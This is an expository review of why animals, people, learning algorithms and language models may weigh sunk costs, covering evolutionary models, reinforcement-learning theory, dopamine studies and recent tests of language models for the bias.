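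where u is the energy in the meal and r is the animal's reserves. If k is zero, hunger makes no difference. If k is negative, a meal counts for more when reserves are low. McNamara and colleagues found that animals survived best with k at −0.2.

To see why, suppose that the animal's reserves are always 8 in good conditions and 2 in sparse ones, and that it eats each food equally often in both. With k at zero, both foods have a stored value of 1.3, so the animal has no reason to prefer either. With k at −0.2, a unit of energy counts as 0.55 in good conditions and 1.82 in sparse ones. The stored value is then 1.22 for A and 1.48 for B, so the animal chooses B. This is safer because, in sparse conditions, A provides less energy than the animal uses, while B provides more. In good conditions, either food fills the animal's reserves, after which extra energy is useless.

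Remembered need helps here because hunger is a sign of sparse conditions, sparse conditions return, and the food that is better in them is worse in good conditions. If hunger came at random, the extra weight would only make the stored values less accurate. The animal must also be unable to remember separate values for good and sparse conditions, since using those would work better. In the starling experiments, both keys gave the same food, so a rule that helps over a whole winter would produce a preference with no benefit.

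### Simpler rules that survive more winters

Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters for each of several rules. Animals using the need-weighted values survived just under 80 percent of the winters. Animals that ate B whenever they had a choice survived almost 91 percent, about as many as animals that always knew the conditions. Animals using a third rule switched to A after A had given two units, and back to B after A had given none. They survived over 85 percent, although they had to remember only which food to choose next. The need-weighted rule did worse because an animal that had come to favor A during a long good spell kept choosing it for a while after conditions turned sparse.

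In a harsher environment, always choosing B was no longer best. Food A gave 1.6 units in good conditions and 0.6 in sparse ones, food B gave 1.1 in both, and the animal could choose in 90 percent of steps. Animals using the switching rule survived about 74 percent of winters, and those that always chose B survived about 70 percent. Animals using the need-weighted rule survived only about 5 percent, even with the best value of k.

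These results are strong evidence that selection would not favor the need-weighted rule over every alternative in the environment McNamara and colleagues described. They don't refute the narrower claim that an animal limited to one stored value per food does better if it takes need into account. But starlings can remember how long each key takes to deliver food, which is more than the model allows them to store.

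One advantage of the need-weighted rule is that the animal doesn't have to know in advance which food is safe. Halpern and Seeman reply that evolution could build in this knowledge if it stays true for long enough, or that the animal could track its last 10 to 15 payoffs. Tracking payoffs requires more memory, which makes the comparison less even. They also cite a private communication from Kacelnik that animals' preference for the food they encountered in hard times fades once they experience both foods in the same state. This suggests that animals use remembered need mainly until they have better information.

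The model implies that the preference should be weak in species whose hunger is a poor guide to future conditions. If these species showed it as strongly as others do, this explanation would be wrong.

### When past spending replaces a forgotten reason

Baliga and Ely's theory also attributes the sunk-cost effect to poor memory. A forgetful investor judges a project by its starting cost. In their experiment, a project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost another 1 or 10 to finish, with equal chances in each case. Nobody should pay 6 to start a project worth 7, because the best possible result is 7 − 6 − 1 = 0. An investor who remembers paying 6 can therefore infer that the project is worth 12, and should finish it even for 10. If the investor remembers paying 1, the project could still be worth either amount, so its expected value is 9.5 and paying 10 to finish it would be a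 mistake.

High past spending can also give an investor reason to abandon a project sooner, if a high starting cost suggests that later costs will be high too. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect.

They had 100 business students decide whether to start each of 20 projects, then decide whether to finish the ones they had started. For some projects, the screen at the second stage showed both 7 and 12, and students had to remember which was the true value. When finishing these projects cost 10, students finished 43 percent of those that had cost 6 to start and 34 percent of those that had cost 1, a difference that could easily be chance. When the screen made it clear that the project was worth 12, students were much less willing to continue after spending more, finishing 58 percent of the expensive projects and 90 percent of the cheap ones. Forgetting shifted the difference by 41 percentage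 points in the direction the theory predicts, a highly significant change.

The theory doesn't predict the bias among students who knew the value, since they had nothing to infer from past spending. Baliga and Ely suggest that people habitually treat large sunk costs as a sign of overruns, even where that inference doesn't apply. Baliga told Quartz that sunk-cost thinking may be "hardwired".

If people respond to sunk costs only because they have forgotten a project's value, a reliable record of that value should remove the effect. Setting the starting cost at random after they commit to the project should also remove it, because the cost would then give no information about why they began. If the effect persisted despite both changes, that would refute the theory as an account of how people reason, but an inherited habit could still explain the effect.

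The same inference that helps the investor can mislead researchers. Projects that cost more to start tend to be better, because investors reject the poor ones. So even investors with perfect memories will seem to favor projects with high sunk costs, unless the researcher knows what each project was worth.

### Resisting temptation and defending a harvest

Eswaran and Neary (2013), in *The Evolutionary Logic of Honoring Sunk Costs*, propose that the bias evolved to offset a tendency to give up too easily. In their example, a person has cleared and planted a field and must work more to get a crop, but a temptation appears that she can enjoy at once if she abandons the field. Eswaran and Neary assume that older parts of the brain give too little weight to delayed rewards, which makes her too likely to choose the temptation. Selection can reduce this problem by making the remaining work feel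 easier than it is.

Suppose a farmer's harvest is worth 4 units after subtracting the remaining work, but feels worth only 3 because it is delayed. She will abandon the field for any temptation above 3. If the remaining work feels 10 percent less burdensome than it is, she works slightly too hard, which reduces the real value to 3.95, but she now resists temptations up to 3.33. These figures use Eswaran and Neary's formulas, with a crop of four times the square root of effort. Resisting a temptation between 3 and 3.33 gains her about 0.78 units on average, so underestimating the work is worthwhile if such temptations are at least about one-sixteenth as common as smaller ones or none.

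This explains why people might be reluctant to abandon what they have started, but not why they should be more reluctant after spending more. In one of Eswaran and Neary's numerical examples, the remaining work feels least burdensome after a medium investment and more burdensome after a large one. A larger investment also makes the field more productive in the model, which gives even an unbiased person more reason to continue. The model therefore doesn't reliably produce a sunk-cost effect in the strict sense.

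Their second model concerns theft. A producer may have to defend food against an interloper, and each gets a share in proportion to the effort they put in. If effort feels equally burdensome to both, they split the food equally. If the producer feels effort to be 20 percent less burdensome than it is, and the interloper feels it to be 20 percent more burdensome, the producer keeps 60 percent. The producer expects to keep more, so it also produces more. Eswaran and Neary show that selection will make effort feel less burdensome to producers and more burdensome to interlopers, provided that each side can see how determined the other is.

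They extend the first model to cognitive dissonance by treating a person's self-image as the investment and unwelcome facts about their abilities as the temptation. This extension is much more speculative and depends on a separate claim that thinking well of themselves makes people more productive.

An experiment could refute the temptation model by randomly assigning people different investments, or none, and asking how much they would pay to avoid the same remaining work. If those who had invested would pay as much as those who had not, then investing does not make the remaining work feel less burdensome, as the model claims. The theft model would be less plausible if owners gave just as little weight to what they could lose by fighting in species whose intruders cannot tell how determined an owner is.

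### Faster learning with fewer offspring

Höffler (2005), in *Why humans care about sunk costs while animals don't*, starts from the view that only people commit the Concorde fallacy. In this model, an individual makes a choice, learns more about the situation, and can then switch or stay. Someone who commits the fallacy stays regardless of what they learn. This lowers their payoff, but it also works as a kind of self-punishment, because bad first choices lead to worse results and become rare sooner.

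For example, suppose individuals leave 2 offspring after a good first choice, 1.5 after a bad one if they switch, and 1 after a bad one if they stay. Offspring make the same first choice as their parent. Two populations each begin with 100 individuals that make the good choice and 100 that make the bad one. After two generations, the population that switches has 625 members, of whom 64 percent make the good choice. The population that stays has 500, of whom 80 percent do. The population that stays has adapted faster but is smaller after each generation. In Höffler's model it also grows more slowly in the long run, which makes sense if even the better first choice sometimes turns out badly.

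Höffler concludes that animals can never benefit from the fallacy, but that people can if they dislike risk and a bad first choice occasionally leads to a very low payoff, because learning to avoid such choices sooner then matters more to them. A clear sunk-cost effect in animals would contradict the conclusion about animals, but experiments with pigeons and rodents have not settled whether they show one. An experiment on people could test the mechanism by forcing some of them to stay with bad first choices. If they learned to avoid those choices no faster than people who could switch, the fallacy would have no benefit to offset its harm. In this model, the fallacy means staying with a first choice, not staying longer after investing more, so it is closer to over-persistence than to a sunk-cost effect.

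### How much the bias can cost

Any benefit of the bias has to outweigh its harm, which depends heavily on whether an individual foresees its own bias. In *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026) study a car seller who pays c for parking each day, receives one offer a day, and must accept the offer on day T if the car is still unsold. Selling feels worse by λ times the total parking fees already paid, where λ is the strength of the bias.

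An optimistic seller feels this penalty today but expects to be unbiased tomorrow, so waiting always looks better than it is. (Kleinberg and colleagues call this type naive.) Kawase and Nakayoshi use "naive" for a seller who expects today's penalty to stay the same whenever the car is sold. The penalty then reduces the value of selling now and selling later equally, so it doesn't affect the decision. A sophisticated seller knows that the penalty will grow with every fee. With λ = 1, each day of waiting feels twice as costly as it is, so this seller accepts offers that are too low.

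Kawase and Nakayoshi give an example with 12 days, a daily fee of 1, λ = 1, and offers spread evenly between 0 and 8.

| Type of seller | Lowest offer accepted on day 1 | Lowest offer accepted on day 6 | Average profit | Largest possible average loss at any prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 4.0 | 9.0 | 3.12 | 55 |
| Naive | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.76 | 11 |

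The naive seller does exactly as well as an unbiased one. The optimistic seller wants more than 8 from day 6 onward, which nobody will offer. About one time in five, this seller still has the car on day 12, and then loses 7 on average after paying 11 in fees.

The last column gives the worst average loss compared with an unbiased seller. For the optimistic seller the bound is

λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2,

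which is 1 × 1 × 11 × 10/2 = 55 here. With only three days to sell, it would be 1. For the sophisticated seller the bound is λc(T − 1), which grows much more slowly with the number of days.

Losses can grow even faster when step costs can rise. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a task in which the next step costs λ times what the agent has already spent. Quitting feels as bad as paying for one more step, and the agent expects to quit after that step, so it continues. It then faces the same decision with more already spent. With a reward of $100, λ = 1/3 and 12 positions after the start, the expected loss is about $444. An agent that foresees its bias can lose at most λ/(1 + λ) of the reward compared with an unbiased agent, or $25 in this case.

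Selection depends on how often animals meet such tasks, not on the worst possible task. In the car example, the sophisticated seller loses about 5 percent of the unbiased profit, and the optimistic seller loses about 38 percent. An animal is more likely to resemble the optimistic seller, because it would have to predict its own later choices to foresee the bias. The bias could then survive with a small benefit if most of the animal's tasks are short, but it would need a large benefit if most are long.

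### Can such models explain anything?

Baliga and Ely acknowledge that explanations of this kind have critics, citing a 1979 paper in which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that biologists too readily assume a trait is an adaptation and, when one story about its benefits fails, invent another. The models of sunk costs are open to this complaint. Höffler explains why animals lack the bias, while Eswaran and Neary's theft model explains why animals that defend territories might have it. Baliga and Ely can explain a bias in either direction, and when a bias appeared where their theory predicted none, they explained it as an inherited habit.

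Optimal behavior can look irrational in other ways. Economists often assume that someone who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when a third becomes available. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, uses models of state-dependent behavior to argue that an animal can break this rule and still behave optimally. If so many apparent errors can be advantageous in a suitable environment, finding an environment where the sunk-cost effect benefits an animal is weak evidence that the effect evolved there.

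The complaint is less convincing against a model that specifies its environment and the animal's memory in advance. Halpern and Seeman could show that McNamara and colleagues' rule loses to simpler ones because the model was specific enough to simulate. Baliga and Ely's theory could also have been proven wrong, because it predicted which way forgetting would shift people's choices.

Researchers could test remembered need in a similar way. They would first measure how long food shortages last in the habitats of two starling populations, and how well a bird's hunger predicts those shortages. In McNamara and colleagues' model, the best value of k changes with the length of the winter, so researchers could use these measurements to predict which population should show the stronger preference before testing any birds.

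## When a learning algorithm makes past costs count

In the evolutionary models, animals inherit a tendency to weigh past costs. They might also learn it from rewards and costs. If ordinary reward learning were enough to produce this tendency, we would expect to find it in nearly every animal that learns, and in programs trained with step costs. But the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not predict it.

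In that theory, a state is complete if it includes everything about the present situation that affects later costs and rewards. The value of a complete state satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)].

Here r is the reward for the next step, with costs counted as negative, and s′ is the state that follows. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent takes the action with the highest expected total. Costs incurred before reaching s don't appear in the equation, so they don't affect the value of s.

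Suppose two chains of steps each end in a reward of 10. The long chain has five steps that cost 1 each, and the short chain has one. Just before the reward, the agent sees a green light on the long chain and a red light on the short one. Without discounting, the start of the long chain is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the start of the short chain is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should choose the short chain. But both lights are worth 10, because only the reward remains.

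Temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating such values from experience, gives the same result. After each step, the agent changes its estimate by a fraction α of the prediction error, which is the difference between what it expected and what it now has reason to expect:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

If the estimates start at zero and α is 1/2, each light's estimated value is 5 after one reward, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. The steps before the light change the estimates for earlier states but not for the light. An agent that can choose between the chains may even prefer red for a while, because it soon takes the short chain more often and so learns red's value sooner. After five short trips and one long one, its estimate is 9.7 for red and 5 for green.

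### Past costs in a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the simplest version, the agent makes an action more likely in proportion to the payoff of the whole run, including costs incurred before the action. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of its teaching material on reinforcement learning, sets out to prove that rewards received before an action should not reinforce it, even though this version might seem to make sunk costs count.

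Let π(a|s) be the probability of taking action a in state s, and let C be the payoff the agent has already received. The average contribution of C to the update is

C Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = C ∇Σ π(a|s) = C ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible actions and ∇ is the slope with respect to the agent's adjustable parameters. The probabilities must always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope. Past costs push the probability of continuing up on some runs and down on others, and on average these pushes cancel.

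Past costs still add noise to the agent's updates. Suppose an agent has paid 5 and is equally likely to continue, which brings 1 more, or to stop, which brings nothing. In the usual formula for two actions, the update is +0.5 times the payoff if it continues and −0.5 times the payoff if it stops. Counting the whole run, including the 5 already paid, gives updates of −2 after continuing and +2.5 after stopping. Counting only later payoffs gives 0.5 and 0. Both methods give an average update of 0.25 toward continuing, but the updates that include the past cost fall nine times as far from that average. The agent would therefore need 81 times as many runs to estimate the average equally precisely if it counted the past cost. Stanford's *Policy Gradients* therefore recommends weighting each action by its reward-to-go, the sum of payoffs from that action onward.

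Learning under effort costs is therefore not enough to make an agent prefer a reward that took more effort or stay longer because it has spent more. Adding any of several assumptions can produce one effect or the other.

### Gains measured against need or recent experience

One such assumption is state-dependent valuation, in which the agent learns from how much a reward benefits it rather than from the reward's size. In the chain example, five costly steps would have to leave the agent needy enough for the same reward to benefit it more.

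Alternatively, the agent might measure each payoff against what it has recently been getting. Suppose it keeps a running average that starts at zero and moves halfway toward each new payoff. After one step with a payoff of −1, the average is −0.5, so the reward of 10 counts as a gain of 10.5. After five such steps, the average is −0.97 and the same reward counts as a gain of 10.97. The agent will value green about 4 percent more than red. This is a simple version of within-trial contrast, and it does not require the agent to be short of energy.

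Some evidence suggests that brains measure rewards against their context. According to *Heads for learning, tails for memory*, dopamine neurons adjust their responses to the range of rewards that a signal has shown to be possible, so rewards that differ tenfold in size can produce similar increases in response. A learner that stored these adjusted responses as values could come to prefer a small reward that was the best in a poor setting to a larger one that was middling in a rich setting.

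Engineers also subtract a baseline from payoffs, usually to reduce noise. The lecture notes *ESE650 Note2 Var reduction* show that this leaves the average policy gradient unchanged if the baseline depends only on the state. Such a baseline is the same for every action in that state, so it cannot favor one of them. The running average in the chain example has an effect only because the agent later compares two lights whose values it learned against different baselines.

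### States that leave something out

The Bellman equation's conclusion holds only if the state is complete. Suppose an agent's state includes the color of a light but not the agent's hunger. If the agent always sees green when hungry and red when fed, it will store a higher value for green and cannot correct for hunger later. Adding hunger to the state would only partly solve the problem. The agent would then have separate values for green when hungry and red when fed, but no experience of green when fed, so its choice would depend on how it generalized.

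Missing information can also cause over-persistence. In Navarro and Fantino's pigeon task, quitting after 10 unrewarded pecks averages 21 pecks per reward. A learner that can't count its pecks or sense time, and sees only that the key is lit, has to behave the same way at the 5th peck as at the 50th. Its best strategy is to quit with a probability of about 4 percent before each peck, which averages about 40 pecks per reward, hardly better than the 45 for always finishing. This learner works far too long on bad trials, but its past pecks can't influence it because it has no record of them.

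An agent that remembers its past costs can make better choices, because those costs may carry information about things it cannot observe. Its choices will then depend on those costs, which is appropriate as long as the costs remain informative.

### Larger prediction errors after hard work

Past effort might also strengthen the prediction error itself. Tests of this idea rely on the similarity between dopamine activity and the error in temporal-difference learning. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* describes how dopamine neurons become more active after an unexpectedly good reward, do not respond to a fully predicted one, and become less active after a disappointing one.

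In *The cost of obtaining rewards enhances the reward prediction error signal*, Tanaka, O'Doherty and Sakagami (2019) recorded from 70 dopamine neurons in two Japanese monkeys. In high-cost trials, a monkey had to hold its gaze on a small square for at least 1.6 seconds, which monkeys find difficult. In low-cost trials, it could look around for most of that time and had to hold its gaze for only a tenth of a second. A colored circle then showed whether the monkey would receive 0.3 milliliters of water or nothing, with equal probability. The monkeys made more mistakes in the high-cost trials, so Tanaka and colleagues ended some low-cost trials early to make success equally likely in both.

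This task is close to the example with two chains. Just before the circle appears, the monkey has an even chance of water whatever it has done, so plain temporal-difference learning predicts the same error after either kind of trial. However, the neurons responded more strongly to the circle that signaled water when it followed the long fixation. For the typical neuron, a randomly chosen response after a high-cost trial was larger than one after a low-cost trial about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if cost made no difference. The effect was small but statistically clear (p < 0.001). In another task, with unpredictable water, 19 neurons also responded more strongly to the water itself after high-cost trials. That result only just reached significance in one of the two analyses, and 16 of the 19 neurons came from one monkey.

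Cost made no detectable difference to the neurons' response when the circle meant no water. Tanaka and colleagues suggest this is because the neurons fire only about five times a second at rest, which leaves little room for their firing rate to fall.

The monkeys' behavior partly fit this account. Both moved their eyes faster to the water circle from the high-cost trials. When they could choose between the two water circles, one monkey preferred the high-cost one and the other had no preference. The second monkey did prefer the high-cost circle when choosing between the two circles that meant no water, which is hard to explain by a higher value for the water.

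In a third task, the monkeys learned which of two new pictures led to water, and they learned faster in high-cost trials. The learning rates that best fit their choices were about 65 percent higher in those trials for one monkey and 28 percent higher for the other, if the reported logarithms are natural. By the end, the monkeys chose the correct picture equally often in both kinds of trial.

### Faster learning or a lasting preference

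A stronger prediction error need not lead to a higher final value. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 for the red light, and effort doubles it to 0.2 for the green light. After five rewards of 10 each, the red light is worth 4.1 and the green light 6.7. After 50 rewards, both values are within 1 percent of 10. Once the agent predicts the reward correctly, the error is zero, so doubling it has no effect. An agent that learns this way would prefer the green light only at first.

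If effort increased the reward the agent registers, for example from 10 to 12, the value would settle at 12 and the preference would last. Tanaka and colleagues think this may be what happens, and the strong response to familiar circles supports this idea. The third task can't settle the question, because once a monkey nearly always chooses the picture that leads to water over one that leads to nothing, a further rise in that picture's value would hardly change the monkey's choices.

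Greater effort seems to make people learn more from good outcomes and less from bad ones. Jarvis, Stevenson and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in *Effort Reinforces Learning*, where 140 people made choices by squeezing hand-held force meters. When rewards are uncertain, this can produce a lasting preference, because successes raise an option's value more than failures lower it.

Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026), in *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, provide figures for estimating the size of this preference. In 300 trials, people chose between one picture that took at least 5 percent of their maximum force and another that took at least 44 percent. Each was rewarded with a probability of 0.3 or 0.7, and these probabilities changed without warning every 12 or 24 trials. In the model of effort's effect, the learning rate is

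α = 1/(1 + e^(−G)),

with G = g + φE after a better outcome than expected and G = g − φE after a worse one. E is the force exerted, as a share of the person's maximum, g sets the overall speed of learning, and φ measures the influence of effort.

In the 19 people who took a placebo, φ averaged 0.95. With that φ and a g of 2, which is close to the average, the learning rates for good and bad outcomes are 0.92 and 0.83 after a forceful choice, and 0.89 and 0.88 after a light one. If both pictures were rewarded 70 percent of the time for long enough, the value would average about 0.72 for the picture that required more force and 0.70 for the other. The model also subtracts about 0.09 more for the effort of choosing the forceful picture, so a typical person would still avoid it. If the pictures later required no force, this person would choose the one that had required more force only about 53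 percent of the time.

This bias is much too small to explain the strong preferences found in some animal experiments. It would also disappear if the reward were certain, because a learner that already expects the reward has no disappointments to discount. The pigeons in Clement and colleagues' experiment always received food after the rewarded colors, so their 69 percent preference needs another explanation.

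### Evidence that dopamine causes the effect

In the 2026 study, Jarvis and colleagues also gave 23 people sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. The sulpiride group chose the more rewarding picture about 4 percentage points less often than the placebo group. A model in which effort did not influence learning fitted the sulpiride group's choices best, whereas the model with effort fitted the placebo group's best. The researchers conclude that dopamine supports the effect of effort on learning.

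The main comparison does not fully support that conclusion. One of the three models had a constant difference between learning from good and bad outcomes, and another had a difference that depended on effort, but none had both. The sulpiride group showed a large constant difference, so the constant model could have fitted them best even if effort still had some influence. The study was designed to compare each person on both treatments, but people changed their strategy after the first session, so Jarvis and colleagues compared two small groups using only that session.

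The effect may help people who dislike effort. In simulations, agents with a strong dislike of effort chose correctly about 4 percentage points more often when effort had a large influence on their learning. Agents with a weaker dislike of effort did not benefit. Among the people on placebo, none of the relationships between accuracy and these traits was significant, so this advantage remains hypothetical.

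Experiments on mice also suggest that dopamine responds to past cost. Stanford Medicine's *The bigger the bucks, the bigger the (dopamine) bang* describes a study in which mice released more dopamine when they had to poke their noses into a hole more times, or endure stronger shocks, for each reward. Some rewards were sugar water and others were direct stimulation of dopamine release, which provides no energy, so a greater need for food is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a mouse that needs more pokes also waits longer and may be less able to predict when the reward will come, in which case plain temporal-difference learning would also predict a larger error. Tanaka and colleagues avoided this problem by making high-cost and low-cost trials equally long.

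*Cholinergic modulation of dopamine release drives effortful behavior* (Touponse, Pomrenze and colleagues, 2025) also reports that effort amplifies dopamine signals, and attributes effortful behavior to the effect of acetylcholine, another chemical messenger, on dopamine release. Acetylcholine may also determine whether an animal learns from the extra dopamine. *Acetylcholine demixes heterogeneous dopamine signals for learning and moving* reports that dopamine in rats acted as a prediction error when it coincided with a pause in acetylcholine release. When it coincided with a burst of acetylcholine, it predicted how vigorously the rats moved but did not produce lasting changes in the neurons receiving it. A larger dopamine response after effort therefore does not by itself show that the animal has learned a higher value.

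People's brain responses show a similar pattern. In *EEG correlates of physical effort and reward processing during reinforcement learning*, participants learned to avoid the choice that usually led to hard physical effort, but scalp electrodes recorded a stronger response to the outcome after they had worked hard. This response could reflect attention or arousal as well as value, so it adds little evidence for a lasting preference.

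### Effort as a sign of progress

The remaining mechanism concerns persistence and works even with an ordinary learning rule. Suppose a task always takes 10 steps that cost 1 each and ends in a reward of 15. After n steps, continuing is worth 15 − (10 − n) = 5 + n. An agent that estimates values from the number of steps it has taken will correctly learn that each step adds 1 to the value of continuing.

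Now suppose that, after training, 10 steps always remain when the agent has to decide. Continuing is then worth 5 at every decision, but the agent will estimate it at 7 after two steps and 13 after eight. If it is offered 8 to stop, it will stop after two steps and continue after eight, although the future is the same in both cases. This fits the definition of a sunk-cost effect, but the agent is only applying an association that was accurate during training.

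Showing the agent how many steps remain may not prevent the mistake. In training, steps taken and steps left always added up to 10, so either could predict the value equally well. A linear learner that measures both from their averages and initially gives neither any weight will learn to add half a unit for each step taken and subtract half a unit for each step left. With 10 steps left, it will value continuing at 6 after two steps and at 9 after eight, so it will again accept the offer of 8 after two steps but refuse it after eight. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to vary steps taken and steps left independently in training, as Pattison and colleagues did for the pigeons that then strongly preferred the easier key.

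An agent that keeps learning should eventually correct the mistake of counting past costs, because it gets less than it expected each time it continues. If it stops learning after training, it will repeat the mistake.

Effort can also become a sign of how large a reward will be, which is how *Training Willpower* explains learned industriousness. The association should depend on what followed the effort, so practice alone may not be enough to create it. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, regular hard exercise did not reliably change how students valued physical effort or how much effort they chose to make in another task.

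### What common training methods assume

Standard reinforcement-learning programs don't include most of the features that make an animal prefer a reward it worked hard to get. The designer usually defines the reward without reference to any need of the agent, and the learning rate doesn't rise after a costly step. An engineer could add either feature, but training with a step cost doesn't introduce them.

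It is more common to measure rewards against their context. One way to train language models is to generate several answers to the same question and reinforce each according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. A mediocre answer among bad ones can then be reinforced as much as an excellent one among good ones. The comparison is fair within one question, but the model may learn to give the same mediocre kind of answer to other questions, where a better kind is available.

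Such methods often give every token in an answer the same credit, so a length penalty also penalizes later tokens for the earlier ones. By the argument above, this adds noise but does not favor continuing on average. Some versions also divide by the spread of scores within the group, so the effect cancels only approximately.

Incomplete states are harder to avoid, because a program that browses websites or writes software rarely observes everything that will affect its success. Many such programs can read a record of their earlier steps, so they can learn to use past effort as evidence of whether they will succeed. What they learn should depend on the tasks in their training. The same algorithm should make an agent more willing to continue as its effort adds up if most attempts that have already run long succeed soon afterward, and quicker to quit if such attempts usually turn out to be hopeless.

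## Language models tested for sunk-cost effects

Large language models first learn to predict text written by people, and many then receive further training on rewards. The text includes many stories of people who keep spending money on failing projects because they have already spent so much, along with textbooks that warn against doing this. A language model could therefore reproduce the sunk-cost effect, or avoid it, because of these examples and warnings in its training text.

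Researchers have tested language models either by describing a past investment and asking the model what to do next, or by giving the model a record of its own earlier actions and letting it continue the task. The first method resembles the questionnaires that Arkes and Blumer gave to students. The second is closer to the animal experiments, because the model has to continue or change course.

### Two divisions and twenty million dollars

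Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on escalation of commitment for o4-mini, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies. In the first study, the model played a financial executive dividing $20 million between a company's two divisions, five years after one of them had received $10 million. The model had chosen which division got the earlier investment in half the trials, and a predecessor had chosen in the rest.

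People in the original experiment gave the most money to failing divisions they had chosen themselves. The model gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. It gave a successful division about $14 million in both cases. Its funding therefore followed the divisions' performance. As in the typical study of people, though, the amount already invested never varied, so its effect can't be measured.

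In the second study, the model advised another executive. It never endorsed putting more money into a failing division. However, it endorsed moving money away from a failing division only 12.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.8 percent for a successful one. A sensible adviser would do the reverse, which suggests a problem with the task or with the coding of the answers.

Two copies of the model then discussed a failing investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2 percent of trials when one copy had sole authority and the other only advised, and in 99.2 percent when they were peers making a joint decision. The past investment was the same in both groups, so the difference must come from how the copies interacted. Peers may settle on whatever one of them proposes first. It is also unclear how much money they committed, because the paper gives the average share for one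 division as 0.462 in one group and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall, when two groups of this size would average about 0.73.

### A vice president with a divorce and stock options

In the last of the four studies, the model gave a failing division an average of 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget, but it is doubtful that the study tested sunk costs at all. The model played a vice president who had championed the division for over two decades. His stock options depended on the division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college education.

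Every trial had the same long history, so Barkett and colleagues had no version without a prior investment and compared the result with an even split instead. But someone whose stock options depend on a division has a forward-looking reason to support it, even if the company would do better by funding the other one. The prompt also asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have suggested how the character should behave. The study shows that a role with strong personal incentives can change the model's allocation.

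The 2,000 trials are also less informative than a sample of that size would usually be. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 percent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 percent. At least a quarter of the trials must have produced each figure, so the model was largely repeating two answers to a single prompt.

### When every answer is no

Comparing stories with and without a past investment is a better test. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, made this comparison with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in August 2025. Some stories followed the textbook version and others described invented projects. Half the prompts named the experiment, and some gave the model an agreeable or disagreeable personality. Mentioning past spending made no difference to how often the model continued in nine of the 12 combinations of these conditions, and a difference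 of at most 1.9 percentage points in the other three.

The stories stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A small bias would not make a model choose a clearly worse option, so this test could easily miss one. Still, the models showed nothing close to the human effect of about 35 percentage points that Bose used for comparison. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models.

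Recognizing a test does not always lead a model to reproduce its textbook result. Bose found that naming the famous experiment in a conformity task raised the share of answers that followed an obviously wrong majority from 0 to 83.3 percent, but naming the experiment on sunk costs had no such effect.

A model's probabilities can reveal a bias that is too small to change its answer. The model Jev returns a probability for each of several options instead of writing text. In autumn 2026, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues gave Jev 1.13.0 a question from Arkes and Blumer about whether to invest, along with an edited version (*Are AI Decision Models Biased?*). All 2,000 answers were against investing. But when the original question mentioned prior spending, the probability Jev assigned to investing rose from 1.00 percent to 7.12 percent with "No" listed first, and to 5.92 percent with "Yes"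 listed first. In the edited version, it rose from 0.00 to just over 9 percent.

In the original question, these changes multiply the odds of investing by between six and eight, though they look small. If prior spending had the same effect on an otherwise evenly balanced decision, the probability of investing would rise from 50 percent to more than 85 percent. Nobody has shown that it would, and a choice between two nearly equal projects would be a good test.

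It is also uncertain whether the spending itself caused the change. If the question was the one about the plane invisible to radar, the change could have occurred because the plane was nearly finished. Recognition of the original question is a less likely explanation, because the change was larger in the edited version. Familiar wording can still greatly affect Jev's answers. It answered a textbook probability problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version incorrectly all 500 times.

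Other questionnaires have produced mixed results. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by He and Liu that found little sensitivity to sunk costs, and a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which the effect varied in strength and direction between models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included sunk-cost questions in a test of three models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. It found a shift of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but this figure combines sunk costs with three other biases, so it doesn't isolate the sunk-cost effect.

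### Ten searches in the wrong direction

A model with a search tool can get stuck on an unproductive line of inquiry. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied this in fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents. One question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads from the curator to the answer. Another chain leads from the organizing committee to an organization unrelated to the answer.

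Xiao and Yu inserted ten invented searches into the model's record, formatted as if the model had made them. The searches followed the wrong chain in the dead-end history and returned unrelated documents in the neutral history. The two histories had the same structure and differed in length by no more than 5 percent. A third version had no history. In every version, the model could then search or open documents a total of 12 times, so the invented searches did not reduce what it could do next. Xiao and Yu counted a switch if at least one of the model's new searches returned mostly documents from the correct chain.

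The neutral history serves as a control because a long record might impair a model's performance regardless of its content. Comparing the dead-end history only with no history would not separate this effect from any effect of having followed the wrong chain.

The oldest model tested, Qwen3-Next, dates from September 2025, and the newest include Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. When given no history, every model in the table switched in every run.

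| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 |
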